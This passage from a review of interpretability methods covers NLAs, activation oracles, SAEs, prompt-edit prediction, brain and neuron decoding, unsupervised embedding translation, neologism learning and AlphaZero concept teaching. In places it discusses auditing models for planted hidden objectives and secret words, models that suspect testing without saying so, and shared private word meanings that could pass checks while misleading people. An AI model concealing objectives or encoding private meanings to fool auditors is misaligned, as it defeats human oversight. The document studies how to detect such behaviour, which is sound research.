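Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token takes too much compute to be practical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of $w$ neighboring activations instead, after scaling each to length one. Averaging shrinks a signal present at only one token to $1/w$ of its size but preserves one present throughout the window. As $w$ grew, secret words, which the NLA finds mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, became harder to detect. Fabrication became easier to detect until the window extended beyond the invented passage. An auditor who doesn't know how many tokens a thought spans would have to try several values of $w$.

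### When better reconstruction makes descriptions less useful

All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but only some of the scores did. Secret words and injected concepts became easier to find for most of the remaining training. The scores for misleading hints and blog authors' ages stayed roughly flat, and those for historical periods and mathematical methods fell.

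Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about hints and ages, in which case further training would have nothing to add. For historical periods and mathematics, the verbalizer scored higher early in training than it did later, so it was able to report more than it eventually did. Training probably replaced this information with details that helped reconstruction more. This agrees with Chalnev's explanation of why descriptions left out the answers to simple multiplications, and it means an auditor can't choose the best version of an NLA by its FVE.

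In the mathematics test, Qwen had to answer a competition problem immediately, with no written steps. A judge then looked in the description for a method that could plausibly have led to the answer, such as a standard formula. This test also has a weakness, because a verbalizer that recovered the problem from the activation could guess a plausible method whether or not Qwen had used it.

When the larger open models Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B are about to answer an easy competition problem correctly, descriptions of their internal representations usually mention the answer and often hint at a method, but few contain a coherent chain of steps. When the models are about to answer wrongly, the descriptions almost never reveal a mistake that explains the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can write imitation descriptions from the problem alone, and the best of ten allows as good a reconstruction as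 the real description. A successful edit proves little here, because steering Gemma with a vector made for a different problem corrects its answer about as often. Activation oracles are no better on simple arithmetic. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

### Predicting what an edit will change

Karvonen and colleagues make the most direct comparison with the transcript. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model would behave on a changed prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B, misled by the parameter names "max" and "min", misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30.

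Their automatic pipeline, CHIVE, finds such behaviors in thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations. A Claude agent edits each prompt in different ways, reruns the model, and measures how often the behavior occurs. Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit changes the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labeled a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and discarded the rest. The false claims are plausible too, since the agent chose to test them.

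A predictor then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always received the transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The scores below are the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
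| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer consultations, and after an overnight attempt to optimize the instructions, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain it.

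The predictors took the tools' output into account. Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. None of the descriptions mentioned this limitation, so Opus correctly predicted that reminding Gemma that a chatbot has to write replies wouldn't change its recommendation. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", which it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which misled Opus into thinking that the default setting didn't matter. Overall, NLA descriptions made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

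Descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior, but almost never stated explicitly that one caused the other. A judge found such a statement for only 3 of 479 claims about edits that had an effect. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of those claims and for 30% of claims about edits that had no effect, but adding these clues to the prediction from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001.

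This fits the flat scores on Bazzani and Mossing's hint test, which also depends on what the model would have done otherwise. It also helps explain why NLAs did better in the planted-objective audit. Karvonen and colleagues point out that planted training leaves traces of something foreign to the conversation, such as a reward model in a conversation about a recipe, and an auditor can look for these. The cause of ordinary behavior is often a detail of the prompt, which everyone can already see. The auditor still has to connect that detail to the behavior, and activations may not contain the connection in a form that current tools can read.

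Two limits of the experiment favor the transcript. Every behavior in it has a cause that someone can isolate by editing the prompt, but auditors most need interpretability tools when no such edit exists, such as when a model suspects it is being tested and doesn't say so. The predictors also couldn't edit or steer the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. So the result doesn't show that NLAs are useless for harder cases. Still, they failed on cases where their answers could be checked, which is a reason to trust them less when checking isn't possible.

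Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to make these predictions without any description of activations. After training on CHIVE's results, Qwen3-8B came close to Opus 4.8 at predicting its own behavior. If it had been using special knowledge of its internals, another model with the same training should have done worse. But Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's behavior just as well, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. By contrast, Li, Guo and colleagues found that models predicted the effect of hints on themselves better than on other models. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ.

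The methods need different things from an investigator, so the choice between them depends on what is already known:

| Method | What must be known beforehand | What comes out | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | Nothing | Guesses and predictions in words | One request to a capable language model | Predicted the effects of prompt edits as well as any tool-assisted method in Karvonen and colleagues' tests |
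| Editing the prompt and rerunning | A guess about the cause | The change in how often a behavior occurs | About $1 to $2 per investigation, plus running the target model | Renaming two parameters cut an error from 26 to 1 in 30 responses |
| Probe | The property, with labeled examples | A score for that property | Very low | Beat descriptions on all of Chalnev's questions |
| SAE | Nothing for training, but finding the right feature often takes labeled examples | Amounts of labeled features, and a remainder | High to train and label, low to run | Features for numbers ending in 91 supported the account of the rigged calculator |
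| Activation oracle | A question, and training questions with known answers | An answer in words | Retraining a language model, then a short text per question | Found secret words 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier internal method |
| NLA | A layer and the tokens to describe | A text of several short passages for each activation | A day and a half on 16 processors for Gemma-3-27B, then about 500 tokens per activation | Raised wins in the planted-objective audit from under 3% to between 12% and 15%, according to Anthropic |

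## 2022–2026: Representations with no ready human words

An NLA's verbalizer begins as a copy of its target, so it can write English before it has learned anything about activations. This doesn't work for a model that completes protein sequences, chooses chess moves or predicts sensor readings, because a copy of it couldn't write English. Researchers can attach a separate language model, but it has never received the target's vectors, so it needs examples to learn from. When the target is a language model, the text it was processing gives at least a rough idea of what an activation contains, but a string of amino acids doesn't unless someone has studied the protein and written down what it does.

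A model may also represent something that people have no word for. This difficulty is separate from whether the model processes words, because it can occur in a language model, while a vision network that has never processed a word may still have a neuron for dogs.

### Brain activity paired with pictures

Recorded brain activity isn't language either, but researchers can show people captioned photographs and pair each recording with the photograph's caption. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (Bosch, Anthes and colleagues, 2025) did this with brain scans of four people. Its system, CorText, divides the brain into regions and trains a small network for each region to turn its activity into vectors like those a language model uses for words. The language model Llama 3.1 receives these vectors followed by a question, and writes the answer.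 Training first adjusts only the small networks, then also lightly retrains the language model. Each person needs a separate version of the system.

CorText's most common caption score for one participant was 0.81. People's own captions for the same photographs averaged 0.87, and a model trained on shuffled recordings scored 0.46. When Bosch and colleagues removed all zebras from the training data, CorText described zebras as horses or giraffes. Asked to choose between a zebra, a surfer and an airplane, it chose the zebra every time it gave a valid answer. A version trained without airplanes was right in only 58.3% of its valid answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

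When the researchers raised the recorded activity at the 1% of points that respond most to faces, CorText mentioned people more often in scenes that had none. Lowering it had the opposite effect. This changes CorText's input, so it shows what CorText relies on, but not what the viewer would have seen.

The captions describe the photograph rather than the viewer's response to it. If the viewer mistook a dog for a wolf, training would still reward "dog". Like the human simulator, CorText learns what a person would say about the picture.

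In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) studied single neurons in mice watching a film. They used LLaVA, an existing model that describes images and normally receives 576 vectors per image from an image encoder called CLIP. They trained a network to predict these vectors from the neurons' activity, then gave the predictions to LLaVA in place of the real vectors, without further training the language model.

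They compared LLaVA's sentences with automatic captions of the frames, on a scale where unrelated sentences score about 0 and equivalent ones about 1. On 200 held-out frames from the middle of the film, the average was 0.367, compared with 0.020 for random words. Random words are a weak baseline, since the same paper reports a score of about 0.28 for a random caption. When the network was trained on only the first 200 frames and tested on the other 700, it scored 0.170, lower than a random caption.

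A fairer test used photographs that were not in the network's training data. The sentences scored 0.282 against the right captions and 0.222 against captions of other photographs, a significant but small difference. Some sentences were impressive, such as "a tiger walking through the grass". Others mentioned chairs and parked cars, and there is no reason to think that a mouse's neurons represent these as such. The network was trained to match CLIP's representation of each frame, and LLaVA turned that representation into words.

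Language may also suit some neurons better than others. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) described 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of a macaque's cortex, and 205 from V4, a later area. The researchers used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. For each neuron, they searched 1.2 million images for the 15 that should activate it most and the 15 that should activate it least. A language model summarized captions of these images, an image generator drew new pictures from the summaries, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

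Pictures meant to activate a neuron drove over 96% of neurons in both V1 and V4 above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Pictures meant to suppress a neuron brought 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56% of V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that what suppresses V1 neurons may be too low-level for words. These results depend on the twin, since nobody showed the new pictures to the monkeys. Features that are hard to put into English can still have a good description, since people can compactly describe what activates V1 neurons with a mathematical function that has an orientation and a spatial frequency.

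### Translation without any pairs

Nobody has captions for the calls of sperm whales. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when translation is possible without any paired texts. Belief matching didn't need pairs either, but it did need the situations in which each message occurred. Here the only evidence is a collection of source texts $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ and a prior $\rho$, which gives the plausibility of any English text. The method considers a family of translators $f_\theta$ and picks the one whose output is the most plausible overall:

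$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}$$

Their illustration has three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English speaker knows four facts: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (a kind of small crustacean). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". With four animals there are 16 possible English sentences of this kind. In one of the paper's models, the prior would give each of the four known facts a probability of 5/32 and each other sentence 1/32. In bits, a known fact then costs about 2.7 and any other sentence costs 5. Three possible translators compare as follows:

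| "siarc" | "eog" | "bennog" | Known facts among the translations | Total cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shark | salmon | herring | 3 of 3 | 8.0 |
| shark | herring | salmon | 1 of 3 | 12.7 |
| salmon | shark | herring | 0 of 3 | 15.0 |

The correct translator wins without anyone having translated a word. For random networks of facts like this one, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the share of mistranslated sentences is, with high probability, at most of the order of

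$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

where English has $n$ animals, the source language has $r$ of them, $d$ is the average number of facts per animal, and $\alpha$ measures how far the facts in the two languages agree. Collecting more sentences shrinks the part with the square root, but the rest depends only on the languages. A larger $d$ helps because a wrong translation then contradicts more facts. Complex languages are therefore easier to translate than simple ones, given the same amount of agreement.

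A second model makes no assumption about grammar. It assumes that a share $\alpha$ of all texts is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". If there are $|\Theta|$ possible translators and $|T|$ source texts before the nonsense is removed, the error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log |\Theta|}{\alpha \min(m, |T|)}$$

so the translator has to be simple compared with the language. Both results assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the prior never rules out a true translation. They also ignore how long it would take to find the best translator, and the experiments used only small artificial languages.

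This method might be applied to a chess network, with a language model trained on chess commentary as the prior. But choosing the most plausible translations favors what commentators already say, so an unfamiliar concept would probably come out as the nearest familiar one. Goldwasser and colleagues allow that even an ideal translator might have to render whales' talk about sonar as "something about echolocation". They also point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, so fluent and consistent output wouldn't prove that the translation was right.

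In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one encoder's text embeddings into another's without paired examples, using a method called vec2vec. A text embedding represents a whole text as one vector, and different encoders give the same text incompatible vectors. Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with the same objective and on the same kind of data nevertheless converge on a shared structure, and that one can learn to translate between their representations from unpaired vectors alone.

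Suppose that $F_1$ translates from the first encoder's space to the second's, and $F_2$ translates back. Both go through a shared intermediate space. One part of the training penalizes translated vectors that a separate network can distinguish from real ones. Another penalizes a round trip that ends far from where it started:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert F_2(F_1(x)) - x\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert F_1(F_2(y)) - y\rVert^2$$

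As with Chalnev's oracles, the translation could be wrong even if the round trip is perfect. For example, $F_1$ could turn vectors about witches into vectors about recipes, and $F_2$ could turn them back. So vec2vec also requires translation to preserve the dot product between any two vectors, which measures their similarity. A text about witches should stay close to one about wizards and far from one about bread. This rules out most such swaps, provided the two encoders represent the same texts as similar.

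Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per encoder, with no passage shared between the two encoders. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. They then translated the vectors of new passages from the same source and looked for the closest of 8,192 candidates. Across the 20 pairs of encoders, the correct candidate was the closest 82% to 100% of the time. Some pairs are weak evidence because their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, but for most pairs the untranslated vectors matched about 0% of the time.

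Translation was less reliable on medical records, which differ from the training passages. The translator from the encoder Granite to the encoder GTE found the right record only 8% of the time, compared with 95% for tweets. The average cosine similarity to the correct vector was 0.85 in both cases. Medical records probably resemble each other so much that a translated vector can be close to the correct one but even closer to those of many other records. As with the FVE of an NLA, the average similarity can be high even when the translation loses the details that distinguish one text from another.

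After translation, one can apply tools made for the known encoder, including ones that reconstruct text from a vector. Jha and colleagues report that this reveals sensitive information about the original documents, such as the topic of an email. The method turns unlabeled vectors into English without paired examples, but both encoders learned from text. The conjecture doesn't cover translation from a protein model to a language model, since the two are trained on different kinds of data.

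### Training new words

Even with a good translation method, English may not have the right words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, calling a neuron a "sentiment neuron" encourages researchers to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. They propose giving the machine's concept a new name, to remind people that its meaning is still unknown. They say a useful word leaves out most details, so that it applies in many situations, and combines with other words.

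One objection is that people could describe any machine concept with existing words if they used enough of them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are impractical, like describing a house every time one wanted to mention it. Their argument is therefore mostly about convenience, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, contrary to the view that larger models will come to share human concepts. Their prediction is plausible for specialized skills, but they don't have direct evidence for it.

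Their method adds a new word $w$ to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its vector, $E_w$. Each training example has a prompt $x$ that contains the word, a response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a response $y_r$ that doesn't:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

The loss is low if the word makes the first response more likely relative to the second. All other weights stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

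In one test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had, on average, only about a 20% chance of having guessed a given number. A new word trained to mean "different from before" made its guesses much more varied. Another word was meant to convey a machine concept to people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained it on the responses Gemma itself had rated highest and lowest. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this kind of good, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses. The effect on the ratings was modest. "Extremely" good responses averaged 3.8 out of 5, and the opposite averaged 3.2.

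A new word lets people refer to a concept, but it doesn't tell them what the concept is. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, therefore asked the model to explain its new words. They trained words for seven concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and short answers, in a small version of Gemma. They put twelve questions about each word to Gemma, and a stronger model condensed the answers into an instruction. To test the instruction, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the gap between ordinary behavior and the training examples it closed:

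$$\frac{\text{score with the instruction} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average, and the instructions closed 83%. For wrong answers, the instruction closed 127% of the gap, going beyond the training examples. For a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, the instruction closed only 32%, while the word closed 103%.

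Unlike the FVE, this test measures how a description affects the model's behavior. But the stronger model received whole answers that contained the new word, and it may have used Gemma's behavior in them rather than Gemma's explanations. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect this happened with "like". People already have words for all seven concepts, so success with them doesn't show that a model could explain a concept people lack.

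A harder concept was "responses that the model Gemini finds more probable than its usual answer". It is easy to define, but few people could describe such responses. A new word for it succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% for five examples in the prompt. At least for this small model, the word conveyed something that the examples didn't, but nobody put it into English.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that meant "answer in a single sentence", and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

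Dingeto exposed private codes by giving descriptions to a reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbalizer. But if several models share an odd meaning for a word, an independent reconstructor might interpret the word as intended, and the description would pass the check while still misleading a person.

### Teaching chess concepts by example

AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games, has no vocabulary to add a word to. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach people these concepts without describing them.

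They represent a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activation space. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Let $z_t^+$ be the activation at step $t$ of the continuation it prefers, and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same step of a worse one. The method looks for the direction with the smallest sum of absolute values that is at least as strong in the preferred continuation at every step:

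$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

Minimizing this sum favors directions with few nonzero numbers. A working version must also exclude the zero vector, which satisfies every condition. The method uses no human labels, because the contrast comes from AlphaZero's own preferences.

Most directions found this way were useless or familiar. To filter them, Schut and colleagues collected positions that showed each concept and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later one in those positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the earlier version on the positions and kept the concept only if the training helped on new positions of the same kind. Finally, they kept only the directions they could rebuild more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's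 games than from activations in human games, which removed another 27.1%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any label or explanation. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
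|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because this mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Even with the larger error, the gain would be unlikely to come from chance alone.

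It is less clear that the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only that strange moves tend to be correct in the puzzles, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept positions with random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The grandmaster study had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so it could not measure how much of the gain was specific to the concepts.

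One concept shows why the researchers didn't rely on descriptions. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, a description that could apply to much good chess. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.
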